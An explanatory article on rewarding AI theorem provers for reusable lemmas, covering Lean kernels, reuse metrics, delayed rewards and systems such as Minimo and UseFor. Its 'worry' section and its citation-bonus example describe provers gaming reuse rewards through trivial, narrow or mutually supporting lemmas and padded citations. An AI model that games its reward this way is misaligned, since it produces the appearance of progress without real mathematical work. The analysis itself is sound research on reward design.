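# Rewarding theorem provers for lemmas they reuse

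## What does it mean to reward a prover for a reusable lemma?

Automated theorem proving uses computer programs to find mathematical proofs. In most current systems, the prover is a large language model that writes proofs in a formal language, and a separate program, part of a proof assistant, checks them. Some provers keep the intermediate results they prove (lemmas) and use them in later proofs. In a few of these systems, the designers reward the model, or decide which lemmas to keep, according to how often later proofs use each lemma. They hope to build a stock of lemmas that makes hard theorems easier to prove, but they risk training the prover to produce lemmas that score well without helping.

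### Proof assistants, kernels and lemmas

A proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle is software for stating theorems in an exact symbolic language and checking their proofs. Users rarely write out every logical step. They give tactics, which are commands like "rewrite with this equation" or "argue by induction on n", and the software expands these into a full proof in a much simpler core language. The kernel, the small trusted part of the system, then accepts or rejects the full proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains that the kernel can stay small because the core language is simple. In Lean, the kernel checks each new theorem or definition before later proofs can cite it. Isabelle descends from a similar design in which only the kernel can create a theorem. A step hallucinated by a language model therefore leads to a rejected proof, not a false theorem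 in the library.

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and the file's imports, but it may not mean what its author intended. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, the editor's usual check mark also appears when an imported result rests on `sorry`, a keyword that stands in for a missing proof. The same page puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in its "malicious" category and describes stricter checks for high-risk cases. With those checks in place, confirming that a lemma is true is not the hard part of rewarding it.

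A lemma is a proved statement that serves in the proof of something else. Formally nothing separates it from a theorem, and Lean code can use the same keyword for both:

```lean
theorem swap_front (a b c : Nat) : a + (b + c) = b + (a + c) := by
  rw [← Nat.add_assoc, Nat.add_comm a b, Nat.add_assoc]

theorem target_one (x y : Nat) : x + (y + x) = y + (x + x) :=
  swap_front x y x

theorem target_two (p q r : Nat) : 2 * (p + (q + r)) = 2 * (q + (p + r)) := by
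  rw [swap_front p q r]
```

`swap_front` states that swapping the first two numbers in a sum of three doesn't change the total. Its proof regroups the sum, swaps the two numbers and regroups again, citing an older lemma about addition at each step. The proofs of the other two theorems get their results by citing `swap_front`. Each proof that cites a lemma counts as one use, and every use after the first is a reuse, so `swap_front` has two uses and one reuse.

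Counting reuse needs no human judgement, because a checked proof contains a record of what it cites. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extracted these records from Mathlib, the largest mathematical library for Lean, and found 308,129 declarations with about 8.4 million dependencies among them.

### What the usual reward pays for

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule gives it a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The rule for provers is usually binary. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, write it as g(Y) = 1 if Lean accepts the proof Y and 0 otherwise.

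A common training method asks the model for a group of attempts at the same theorem and compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i. The result is called the advantage, and it sets how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that attempt. If Lean accepts two of eight attempts at `target_one`, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted proof gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58.

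Now suppose that one of the accepted proofs states and proves `swap_front` and then cites it, as above, while the other does everything inline:

```lean
theorem target_one_inline (x y : Nat) : x + (y + x) = y + (x + x) := by
  rw [← Nat.add_assoc, Nat.add_comm x y, Nat.add_assoc]
```

Both earn a reward of 1 and both get +1.73. Only one leaves a statement that `target_two` can cite, and the reward doesn't depend on that. The training objective in Kim and Yun's work may even slightly disfavor the lemma, because it divides each attempt's contribution by its length. A short accepted proof is therefore reinforced more per token than a long one, and a lemma cited only once usually makes a proof longer.

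Finer-grained rewards don't automatically fix this. Kim and Yun also score individual tactics, which helps the model learn from proofs that fail partway, but once Lean accepts a proof, every tactic in it scores 1. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tries bonuses for the number of tactics, their degree of automation and the progress each makes on the open goals. All of these rewards are based on a single proof, but whether a lemma is reusable depends on proofs the model hasn't written yet.

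Given such rewards, it's not surprising that provers treat lemmas as disposable. According to *MathlibLemma* (2026), several recent systems write lemmas to help solve one hard problem, then often discard them or leave them tied to that problem's context.

### The case for rewarding reuse

Turning a fact into a lemma shortens the total proof text only if the lemma is used more than once, which is why designers care about reuse and not just use. Suppose that a fact takes 30 lines to prove and one line to cite. If ten theorems need it, proving it separately in each takes 300 lines, while proving it once as a lemma and citing it ten times takes 40. If only one theorem needs it, the lemma version takes 31 lines instead of 30.

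Shorter proofs are also easier to find. If a model gets each line right 98% of the time and errors are independent, a 30-line argument succeeds about 55% of the time, while a one-line citation of a lemma succeeds 98% of the time. Errors aren't actually independent, but shorter proofs still succeed more often. Citing lemmas would therefore let the model prove some theorems it couldn't prove before.

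Mathematicians also keep only a small share of what they prove. Kaliszyk and Urban (2014), in *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, studied Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres. Its library has 23,323 named theorems, and checking it took about 1.7 billion kernel inferences, each of which proves a statement. That is one named theorem for about every 74,000 statements. This ratio exaggerates how selective people are, because a routine step such as simplifying a polynomial can trigger tens of thousands of inferences that nobody would think of naming. But a much coarser trace, built from the tactics, still has about 1.07 million entries, or about 46 for each named theorem.

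Library authors don't always keep the right lemmas. Kaliszyk and Urban cite earlier experiments that revealed duplicate theorems and weak versions of stronger ones in the big libraries, as well as strong lemmas that nobody had named, so authors proved them repeatedly. A program that counts how often each lemma is used could help choose which ones to keep.

How much a prover can gain from reusable lemmas probably depends on the area of mathematics. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) treats a lemma or definition as a short name for a long string of symbols, with place notation for numbers as the model case. Written in units, 999,999 takes 999,999 symbols; with extra names for 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000, it takes 54. Mathlib shows a similar pattern. Each further layer of definitions roughly doubles an entry's fully expanded length, while the text a person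 writes for it stays about the same length. The longest entry expands to around 10^104 primitive terms.

The same paper proves that names help far less in strings where the order of symbols matters and no rules relate one string to another. Even if the number of names grows polynomially with string length, the saving is only linear. The paper treats these strings as a model of all valid deductions, and human mathematics as a small, unusually compressible part of them. These are toy models, and the Mathlib data are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. If it is roughly right, a prover that explores arbitrary true statements will find few lemmas worth naming, so it needs some signal for where the good ones are, and reuse is a candidate.

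### The skill library that provers borrowed

Library learning means building up a stock of results from a system's own work so that later problems become easier. The best-known recent model for it is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays Minecraft by having the language model GPT-4 write small programs, such as one that crafts a stone shovel. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether each program worked. If so, the agent stores the program in a skill library with a numerical index of its description. When a new task comes up, the agent retrieves the five most relevant skills and adds them to GPT-4's prompt. More complex skills can call simpler ones.

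Wang and colleagues tested the library by removing it. On four unseen tasks in a new world, the full agent succeeded in all three runs of each task and needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library, the averages rose to between 26 and 36, and one of the three attempts to make a diamond pickaxe failed. A separate test measured how quickly the agent progressed to better tools. The library made no clear difference for wooden and stone tools but helped with iron ones, and the agent made a diamond tool only with the library, in one of three runs. The numbers are rough, with only three runs per condition, but they fit the idea that stored skills matter more as tasks get longer.

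Theorem provers adopted the scheme, starting with systems like *LEGO-Prover* (2023), whose "growing skill library" consists of lemmas that Isabelle has checked. Voyager's prompt does tell GPT-4 to make each function "generic and reusable" because other functions will build on it. But Voyager doesn't train the model's weights, and reusing a skill earns no reward. It is evidence that a library can help an agent, but it provides no evidence about what happens when reuse is rewarded.

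### When a lemma can earn credit

A designer who wants to reward lemmas has to choose the event that triggers the payment.

A prover could be rewarded for a lemma as soon as the kernel accepts the lemma's own proof. *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically* (Dong, Mahankali and Ma, 2024) does this, giving a correct new lemma a reward of 1 even if the theorem that prompted it remains unproved and no other proof ever cites it. This encourages the prover to break problems into parts, but doesn't favor lemmas that are useful for many problems.

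The prover could instead get the reward when a search tool retrieves the lemma and places it in the prompt for a new problem. Retrieval is usually based on text similarity, so the lemma might not be relevant, and the prover might not use it.

Or the lemma could earn credit when a proof cites it and the kernel accepts that proof. Only this is reuse credit: a reward, a score or a right to stay in the library that rises with the lemma's uses. It necessarily arrives late, since a lemma that the prover has just written has no reuses yet. It also demands more than a single success. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) separates a prover's ability to use a relevant lemma from its ability to reuse one lemma across several tasks, and a system can have the first ability without the second. (A prover may also copy a lemma's text with small changes without citing it, and a plain count of citations misses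 that.)

Reuse credit can change either the prover or its lemma library. A training reward changes what the prover tends to write next, while a rule that deletes uncited lemmas changes only which lemmas the prover can use. Many systems with a lemma library have neither and store whatever the kernel accepts, as Voyager stores whatever passes its own check. The success or failure of one kind of system isn't automatically evidence about the others.

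### The worry

The kernel guarantees that a lemma is true, but it doesn't check whether the lemma is useful or whether a proof needs the lemmas it cites. Lean would still accept almost any proof if we added the line `have h := swap_front 1 2 3`, which cites `swap_front` even when the proof doesn't need it.

Among human mathematicians, a lemma's citation count is somewhat hard to inflate, because the people who cite it mostly didn't write it and have theorems of their own to prove. A prover with a lemma library may write both the lemma and the proofs that cite it. If reuse earns credit, training will then favour whatever raises the count most easily, whether or not it is good mathematics.

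Suspicion falls on lemmas of these kinds:

- A lemma is trivial if proofs could do without it at almost no cost, as with n + 0 = n, so that its uses pile up while it saves hardly any work.
- A lemma is too narrow if it fits only problems nearly identical to the one it came from, as 3 + (5 + 7) = 5 + (3 + 7) does next to `swap_front`, and so gives no help with held-out theorems, meaning theorems from outside the system that played no part in building the library.
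- Lemmas are mutually supporting if their uses come mostly from the proofs of other lemmas that the system proposed itself, and seldom from a target theorem, one that somebody outside the system has set.

Lemmas can support each other in this sense through a simple chain, without the circular proofs that the kernel rejects. The prover cites one lemma to prove a second, cites the second to prove a third, and collects credit at each step without proving a theorem that anyone asked for. This is an example of library inflation, in which the number of stored lemmas or counted uses grows but the prover can't prove anything more than before.

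## How can the reuse of a lemma be measured?

The crudest way to measure a lemma's reuse is to search proofs for its text or name. More refined methods follow citations through chains of lemmas, account for how hard each lemma is to prove, or train a model to predict which lemmas will help. These methods can rank the same lemmas very differently.

A made-up library shows the problem. Suppose that a prover has proved five target theorems, T1 to T5, and has stored four lemmas:

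| Lemma | Content | Proofs that cite it | Uses | Reuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A copy of a fact already in the standard library | T1, T2, T3, T4 | 4 | 3 |
| L2 | a² + b² ≥ 2ab for all real numbers a and b | T1, T2, T3 | 3 | 2 |
| L3 | L2 with b = 3, so a² + 9 ≥ 6a | T4 | 1 | 0 |
| L4 | A restatement of T5 | T5 | 1 | 0 |

L2 is the lemma to keep. L1 is worthless because the four proofs that use it could cite the original fact instead. L3 is unnecessary because the proof of T4 could cite L2, and L4 is just the proof of T5 moved into a lemma. But L1 has the most uses, so a prover rewarded by the raw count would get the most reward for L1.

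### Copies, names and citations

Let P be the set of accepted proofs and ℓ a lemma. The simplest measure is the number of proofs that contain the lemma's text word for word:

$$V(\ell) = \#\{p \in P : \text{the text of } \ell \text{ occurs in } p\}$$

Searching proofs for exact copies of a lemma's text makes sense for a system like LEGO-Prover, which puts stored lemmas into the language model's prompt so that the model can copy them into its proof. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) searched LEGO-Prover's published logs for such copies. The test misses any copy with an extra space or comment. It also can't detect reuse in systems whose proofs cite stored lemmas by name, because those proofs don't contain the lemma's text.

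Searching for the name is more forgiving:

$$N(\ell) = \#\{p \in P : \text{the name of } \ell \text{ occurs in } p\}$$

*LLM Library Learning Fails* uses this as a looser alternative to V, because a change in spacing or comments doesn't affect it. But a lemma's name can appear in a proof that doesn't depend on the lemma. In one case from that paper, the model named a lemma in a faulty step, and LEGO-Prover's hand-written repair rules then replaced the step, so the verified proof didn't use the lemma. Checking for names can also miss reuse, because a model can copy a lemma and rename it, and Lean's `simp` tactic can apply a library lemma whose name appears nowhere in the prover's text.

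The record of a checked proof avoids most of these problems. If d(p) is the set of statements that the proof p cites directly, then

$$C(\ell) = \#\{p \in P : \ell \in d(p)\}, \qquad \text{reuses} = \max(C(\ell) - 1,\ 0)$$

The table above shows these two numbers. P should contain at most one proof per theorem. Otherwise, if a prover uses the same lemma in eight successful attempts at T1, the lemma is counted eight times although it has helped with only one theorem.

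Even the dependency record needs cleaning. Kaliszyk and Urban found that the simplifier in the HOL Light proof assistant records many inferences during proof search that the finished proof doesn't need. They also found many copies of the same lemmas with different variable names. Merging these copies reduced one record of HOL Light's core library from 2,076,682 lemmas to 1,076,995. Without merging, a lemma's uses can be split among its copies, making it look less used than it is.

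Merging would also expose L1 if L1 copies the library fact exactly or changes only variable names. It wouldn't expose L3, which is a special case of L2 rather than a copy. Special cases seem to be common too. Kaliszyk and Urban translated about 200,000 HOL Light lemmas into a simpler logic and found that more general statements already covered about a third of the resulting formulas.

### Uses through other lemmas

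A direct count undervalues lemmas near the bottom of a theory. Perhaps only one other lemma cites ℓ, but a hundred theorems cite that one. Kaliszyk and Urban therefore define recursive uses, where Named is the set of statements that already have a name in the library:

$$U(i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \in \text{Named} \\ \sum_{i \in d(j)} U(j) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sum includes every statement j whose proof cites i directly. Suppose two unnamed lemmas cite i, and two named theorems cite the first lemma and three cite the second. Then U(i) = 2 + 3 = 5, although i has only two direct uses. In the toy library, if the prover had proved L3 by citing L2, L2 would get a fourth use through T4 and have as many uses as L1.

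U counts routes, not theorems, so a theorem that depends on i in three ways counts three times. These numbers can become enormous. Kaliszyk and Urban used an existing tool on Flyspeck to count routes in the other direction, from a lemma down to the facts it depends on, and the totals exceeded the largest integer the tool could store.

They also tried PageRank, the method that Google developed for ranking web pages:

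$$R(\ell) = f \sum_{j \,:\, \ell \in d(j)} \frac{R(j)}{\#d(j)} + \frac{1-f}{N}$$

Here N is the number of statements and f is a constant, usually 0.85. Each statement j divides its score equally among the statements it cites, so a citation is worth more if it comes from an important proof that cites few other statements. PageRank can score all of Flyspeck in about ten minutes. However, it doesn't account for what the library already contains, so a lemma next to an important theorem scores highly even if the theorem makes it redundant.

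### Soft use

These counts mostly miss lemmas that the model adapts instead of citing. *LLM Library Learning Fails* measures this soft use by splitting the lemma into tokens (pieces of text separated by spaces) and finding the smallest share of them that one must delete or replace for the lemma to appear in the solution:

$$s(\ell, p) = \frac{\min(\text{deletions} + \text{replacements})}{\text{number of tokens in } \ell}$$

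Insertions are free, because the lemma may be only a small part of a long proof. A score of 0 means that all the lemma's tokens appear in the proof in the right order, and 1 means that none do. (The paper's graphs use the opposite scale, with higher values for more use, which corresponds to 1 − s.)

As an example, take the statement of L2 on its own:

`a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 ≥ 2 * a * b`

The inequality has 13 tokens. If a proof contains the same inequality with x and y instead of a and b, and nothing else in the proof matches, turning one into the other takes four token replacements. The score s is therefore 4/13, or about 0.31, rather than 0, even though the mathematics is identical.

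A more serious problem is that free insertions let the matching tokens lie anywhere in the proof, as long as they are in the right order. A long proof contains plenty of brackets, equals signs and keywords, so it will partly match unrelated lemmas. *LLM Library Learning Fails* therefore compares the lemmas in the model's prompt with two control groups: lemmas that the same system wrote but didn't show to the model, and unrelated lemmas by human authors. A match is evidence of soft use only if it is better than the controls' matches. LEGO-Prover's lemmas pass this test for single uses but not for reuse.

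### What counts as "reused"

Papers also differ in how many uses make a lemma "reused". *LLM Library Learning Fails* requires use in at least two solved problems, in line with the counts above. For soft reuse, the lemma must reach the chosen level of similarity in at least two solutions.

Other systems learn lemmas from one set of problems and then try to solve another set. *DreamProver* (2026), for example, builds a lemma library from its attempts to prove training theorems, then uses the library to prove unseen ones. In this setup, it is natural to call a lemma from training reused if at least one test proof uses it.

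A lemma can count as reused under one definition but not the other. Suppose T1 to T5 are training theorems and no test proof cites L2. L2 is then reused under the first definition, because three proofs use it, but not under the second. If we count only test proofs, a lemma that appears in exactly one of them is reused under the second definition but not under the first. Two papers can therefore report very different reuse rates for libraries that work equally well. The test-set definition is closer to the designers' goal of helping with new theorems, but a single use is weak evidence of this if the test problem closely resembles a training problem.

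"Indirect reuse" is ambiguous too. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, it means that a lemma served as an example for the model, not that one lemma's proof cited another. The same paper points out that a system might reuse lemmas while improving its library, and a search of the final solutions would miss that reuse.

Retrieval also limits the measured reuse rate. If none of the lemmas in a problem's prompt appear in another problem's prompt, the model can't reuse a lemma on that problem, however good it is at using lemmas. A low reuse rate may therefore come from poor retrieval rather than poor lemmas.

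### Adding difficulty and length

All of these measures ignore how much work a lemma saves. Kaliszyk and Urban add two more quantities. S(i) is the number of symbols in the lemma's statement, and D(i) counts its recursive dependencies:

$$D(i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \in \text{Named or } i \in \text{Axioms} \\ \sum_{j \in d(i)} D(j) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A high D suggests that the lemma would be hard to prove again from scratch. They combine the three quantities in several ways:

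$$Q_1(i) = \frac{U(i) \cdot D(i)}{S(i)} \qquad Q_1^r(i) = \frac{U(i)^r \cdot D(i)^{2-r}}{S(i)}$$

$$Q_2(i) = \frac{U(i) \cdot D(i)}{S(i)^2} \qquad Q_3(i) = \frac{U(i) \cdot D(i)}{1.1^{S(i)}}$$

They penalize length because a statement twice as long is often just two lemmas joined by "and". The exponent r shifts the weight between uses (U) and difficulty (D). D drops out when r = 2, and U drops out when r = 0.

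To apply Q₁ to the toy library, we assume that all four statements have the same length, so only U · D matters. L1 follows in one step from the fact it copies. We also assume that L2 and L3 each depend on three named facts, and that L4, which contains the whole proof of T5, depends on ten.

| Lemma | U | D | U · D |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| L2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| L1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| L3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

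Including difficulty moves L1 below L2, as it should. But now L4 comes first, because a lemma that restates a hard theorem is also hard to prove.

Kaliszyk and Urban ran into the same difficulty in their experiments. They added high-scoring lemmas to the library, let a learning program choose relevant facts for each theorem, and gave those facts to automated provers with a 30-second limit. To pick the lemmas, they named the one with the best score, recalculated the scores of the others, and repeated. Recalculating matters because U and D stop at named statements, so a lemma loses much of its score once the library contains a closely related one.

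On 1,954 theorems from HOL Light's core library, the best 14 combinations of methods together proved 63.1% without any new lemmas. With new lemmas, the figure rose to 76.5%, but the provers could use lemmas from the human proof of the theorem they were trying to prove. Such a lemma can be nearly as strong as the theorem itself, like L4. When Kaliszyk and Urban excluded these lemmas, the figure fell to 66.2%, a loss of more than three quarters of the gain.

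The choice of formula also made a clear difference on the same theorems:

| Lemmas added according to | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Q₁ = U · D / S | 58.8% |
| Q₂ = U · D / S² | 57.9% |
| Q₃ = U · D / 1.1^S | 57.5% |
| No lemmas added | 54.5% |
| U / S | 52.5% |
| U² / S | 49.4% |
| D² / S | 46.5% |

The percentages seem to pool runs with different settings, so small differences probably don't mean much. Still, the lemmas that scored well on uses and length alone did worse than no lemmas. Unhelpful lemmas can do harm because the learning program passes only a limited number of facts to the provers, and near-duplicates may displace facts that the proof needs.

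The number of lemmas also matters. Of 1,796 Flyspeck theorems, the provers proved 28.8% with no extra lemmas, 27.9% with the best 1,000 and 36.8% with the best 60,000. When Kaliszyk and Urban added every lemma, more than one million in total, the success rate dropped to 21.0%.

Another of their scores asks how much a lemma simplifies the dependency graph. If |U| theorems each depend on the same |D| facts, the graph needs |U| · |D| links. Putting a lemma in between leaves |U| + |D| links, so the saving is

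$$|D| \cdot |U| - |D| - |U|$$

With four facts and ten theorems, the lemma saves 40 − 14 = 26 links. With one theorem the saving is always −1, so a lemma that only one theorem uses never gets a positive score. This is also a simple form of scoring by compression. The score ignores how many steps the lemma's own proof takes, which Kaliszyk and Urban suggest as a reason for its weak result of 47.3% on the HOL Light theorems.

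In the strictest HOL Light test, where the scores for each theorem used only proofs from earlier in the library, the lemmas raised the success rate from 61.7% to 64.8%. This test covered only every tenth theorem, so the difference is about six theorems. On Flyspeck, the success rate of the best 14 methods rose from 36.4% to 44.2% when Kaliszyk and Urban added the new methods, a relative gain of 21.4%. But they had also improved the learning program, and they consider 10% a more realistic estimate of the lemmas' contribution and 5% a conservative one.

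Some of the lemmas that helped look trivial to a person. One theorem became provable with the help of 1 − a + a = 1, (−1) · (−1) = 1 and m + (−m) = 0. All three follow easily from more general facts, but having them available seems to have made the search easier.

### Judging a lemma by what follows from it

Counting uses treats every theorem that cites a lemma as equally important. An older approach asks whether the lemma leads to anything interesting. Puzis, Gao and Sutcliffe (2006), in *Automated Generation of Interesting Theorems*, describe AGInT, a system that derives consequences from a set of axioms and then tries to pick out the interesting ones. One of its scores is usefulness, which TPTP's *Usefulness*, a page from a project that maintains test problems for automated provers, defines as

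$$\text{Usefulness} = \frac{\text{number of interesting children}}{\text{number of children}}$$

A statement's children are the statements that the system derives directly from it. The page's example of a useful statement is that the union of a set with itself is the same set. By contrast, X = X is redundant and seldom useful.

Dividing by the number of children prevents a statement from scoring well just by producing many of them. But the ratio doesn't measure how much a lemma contributes. A lemma whose only child is interesting scores 1, while a lemma with 80 interesting children out of 100 scores 0.8. If we count all five target theorems as interesting, every lemma in the toy library scores 1.

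The formula also needs a separate test of whether a lemma is interesting. TPTP's *AGInT* describes a system that tests this using properties such as the size of a statement's derivation, the number of different symbols in the statement, and how unexpectedly those symbols occur together. Another step removes redundant theorems and special cases of more general ones, and would therefore remove lemmas like L1 and L3.

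*Learning the intrinsic value of theorems* (Vallander, 2026) uses a sum instead of a ratio, then trains neural networks to predict it. The program starts from axioms and derives new theorems at random. It gives each theorem T a beauty score B(T), which is the number of different symbols divided by the total number of symbols, counting all variables as the same symbol. "False if and only if not true" (F ↔ ¬T) has four symbols, all different, so it scores the maximum of 1. The score is set to 0 if the quotient is below a threshold or if the theorem, or any part of it, is already known.

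A theorem then earns intrinsic value from the theorems that the program derives from it:

$$I(T) = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{children}(T)} \big( B(c) + \alpha \, I(c) \big)$$

The constant α sets how much descendants beyond the direct children count towards I(T). (The thesis prints α in front of the whole sum, but its explanation that α = 0 counts only direct children fits the version here.) If T has two children with beauty 0.5 and 0.6, and one of them has a child with beauty 0.4, then I(T) is 1.1 for α = 0, 1.14 for α = 0.1 and 1.5 for α = 1.

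To test the measure, Vallander started new runs with the 200 theorems that ranked highest under different scores and let each run generate a million theorems. The table shows how many beautiful theorems the program found, averaged over ten runs:

| How he chose the 200 theorems | Propositional logic | Predicate logic with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic value, α = 0.001 | 5,623 | 2,742 |
| Intrinsic value, α = 1 | 1,703 | 971 |
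| At random | 2,240 | 962 |
| Shortest first | 1,852 | 584 |

Direct children predicted a theorem's future value well, but giving full credit for distant descendants made the measure no better than chance. Vallander concludes that α was "purely detrimental", which is a little too strong, because α = 0.15 gave the best result with 500 starting theorems in propositional logic. He suspects that the data were too noisy for long chains, partly because the program records only one derivation of each theorem. The experiment is therefore a reason to give indirect uses less weight than direct ones, though it doesn't prove that indirect uses are worthless.

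The neural networks correctly classified 79% to 82% of theorems as having or lacking intrinsic value, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures may be too high. Vallander included the more valuable theorems several times in his data, and his description suggests that he did this before separating the training and test sets. If so, copies of the same theorem could appear in both.

The networks also made the program more productive. In propositional logic, it found an average of 2,992 beautiful theorems per million without help and 9,248 when a network influenced which theorems it built on. When the network also decided which theorems to keep, the number rose to 15,904.

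The weak point is the definition of beauty. Vallander reports that the program still produces countless true but pointless statements, such as "if 1 + 1 = 3, then 2 + 2 = 5", and any theorem that leads to them earns credit. His top 20 for arithmetic also includes t + 0 = t. When a participant in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025) asked which Mathlib lemma an algorithm for interestingness would rank first, one mathematician bet on this fact and another reply predicted that it would score 0; either could be right, depending on the algorithm.

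### Letting a program search for the score

A designer can search for a formula that leads to good mathematics instead of choosing one. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a theory. At each step, the program can define a new concept, state a conjecture or try to settle one with an automated prover. It uses a scoring function to choose which concepts to develop further.

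Some of the functions they tested come from HR, a system from 2000 that also invented concepts and conjectures. HR's "productivity" is close to a plain reuse count:

$$M_{\text{productivity}}(m) = \frac{\#\{m' \in S : \text{the construction of } m' \text{ uses } m\}}{\#S}$$

S is here the set of everything in the theory so far.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then had a language model write new scoring functions as short Python programs. Their method, EvoAbstract, runs FERMAT with each program, keeps the most successful ones and has the model improve on them. A program succeeds if it leads FERMAT to rediscover items from a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems taken from an introductory number theory textbook. Periodically, the model also extracts useful pieces of code that later programs can call.

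Starting from basic arithmetic, FERMAT found an average of 4.44 of these items per one-minute run when it chose its steps at random. It averaged 8.55 with the best of HR's scores, which favors concepts with a short construction, and 5.93 with an equal mix of HR's scores, including productivity. The comparison has no separate result for productivity, so it doesn't show how well a reuse count works by itself. The best programs from EvoAbstract averaged 23.98.

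That is a large improvement, but the researchers used the same 180 items to select the programs and to evaluate them, so the result doesn't show that the scores would work in another area of mathematics. The extra step of extracting code didn't clearly help. Without it, the method reached 22.41 here and did slightly better from two other starting points.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also found that one of the evolved scores rated the concept of equality far too highly. Equality is essential at the start because much else builds on it, but continuing to favor it filled the theory with redundant and empty statements.

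## How does credit for reuse enter a prover's training?

Credit for reuse arrives too late for standard reinforcement learning, which scores a batch of attempts, updates the model and discards the batch. If ten proofs cite the lemma `swap_front` a week after the prover wrote it, the batch containing that attempt has already been discarded, and the update it produced couldn't take those citations into account.

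### A reward with a delay

Suppose that a prover works through theorems in order and adds the lemma ℓ to its library while working on theorem t. A generic reward for that attempt is

$$R_t = r_t + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{H} \gamma^{k}\, u_{t+k}(\ell)$$

Here r_t is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof of theorem t and 0 otherwise, and u_{t+k}(ℓ) is 1 if an accepted proof of theorem t+k cites ℓ. λ sets the weight of a reuse relative to a proof. H is the number of further theorems the designer waits for, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the credit for reuse in more distant theorems.

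These settings matter a lot. If λ = 0.5 and the 2nd, 3rd and 10th theorems after t cite the lemma, its credit is:

| Wait (H) | Discount (γ) | Credit for reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

A short wait or a steep discount undervalues basic lemmas whose reuse builds up slowly. But during a long wait, training changes the prover, which may no longer write anything like the lemma by the time the credit arrives. Many other lemmas also enter the library in the meantime, so it's harder to tell which one made a later proof possible. A common way to avoid the wait is to run the model through a short chain of related tasks before each update. The credit then arrives before the update, but it covers only reuse within the chain.

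The designer must also decide whether to reward the attempt that proposed the lemma, the attempt that cites it, or both. Citing a helpful lemma already raises an attempt's expected reward, because it makes an accepted proof more likely. A bonus for citing may still help early in training, when the prover rarely uses its library and attempts that propose lemmas would otherwise receive no reward.

A citation bonus also rewards padding, such as the unnecessary line `have h := swap_front 1 2 3` from earlier. Suppose all eight attempts at a theorem succeed, four of them contain this line, and a citation adds 0.5 to the reward. The mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the padded proofs get an advantage of +1 and the clean ones get −1. Without the bonus, all eight would have the same reward and would provide no training signal. On theorems the prover has already mastered, the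 training signal therefore comes only from the bonus.

### Minimo

A prover can't earn credit for its own lemmas until it can come up with statements worth proving. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes Minimo, an agent that learns this from axioms alone, without human proofs. A single language model, which starts with random weights, both writes the conjectures and proves them. Each round of training has four steps:

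1. The model writes conjectures in dependent type theory, the kind of formal language that Lean uses. The program blocks any continuation that would break the language's rules, so even the untrained model produces well-formed statements, though many are false.
2. The same model guides a search for proofs. It suggests steps and estimates which partial proofs are promising.
3. The program ranks the proved conjectures by how improbable their proofs were under the current model, then uses percentiles to label them hard, easy or trivial.
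4. The model trains on the proofs and on the labeled conjectures. In the next round, the program asks it for hard ones.

As a simplified example, if the model gives the three steps of a proof probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the whole proof has a probability of 0.045. Training on this proof makes it more probable, so a similar conjecture will look easier in the next round. Because the labels depend on percentiles, what counts as "hard" changes with the prover's ability.

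Early in training, most proof searches fail and by themselves would leave little to learn from. But a failed search often proves other statements, and Minimo treats some of these as if they had been the goal (hindsight relabeling). In propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, the agent got better at both posing challenging true conjectures and proving them.

However, Minimo doesn't store its theorems for later use. A proved conjecture changes the model's weights, but later proofs can't cite it, so there is no reuse to reward. Difficulty isn't a good substitute, because a long and arbitrary formula can be hard to prove without helping with anything else. The paper lists usefulness as future work. *STP*, a self-play system from 2025, also has a conjecturer and a prover, but its aim is to keep large provers improving when they run out of correct proofs to learn from. A conjecture can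 be good training material for that purpose even if no later proof cites it.

### UseFor

*Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, a 2025 workshop paper, adds a measure of usefulness to Minimo's training loop. Its framework, UseFor, judges a theorem by whether later proofs can reuse it and whether it makes proofs more likely. UseFor is one of the very few provers whose training gives credit for reuse.

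The abstract doesn't give a formula for the second criterion. One natural version compares the prover's chance of proving a theorem T with and without the lemma:

$$\Delta_T(\ell) = P(\text{prove } T \mid L \cup \{\ell\}) - P(\text{prove } T \mid L)$$

L is the rest of the library. In the earlier example, citing a lemma raised the chance of success from 55% to 98%, so the lemma would score 0.43.

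The two criteria should catch different bad lemmas. In the toy library, L1 (the copy of a standard fact) has three reuses but would score about zero on likelihood, while L4 (the restatement of T5) would score well on likelihood but has no reuses. Requiring a lemma to do well on both criteria would exclude L1 and L4 and keep L2. Adding the two scores might not, since a high score on one could make up for a zero on the other. The abstract doesn't specify which rule UseFor follows.

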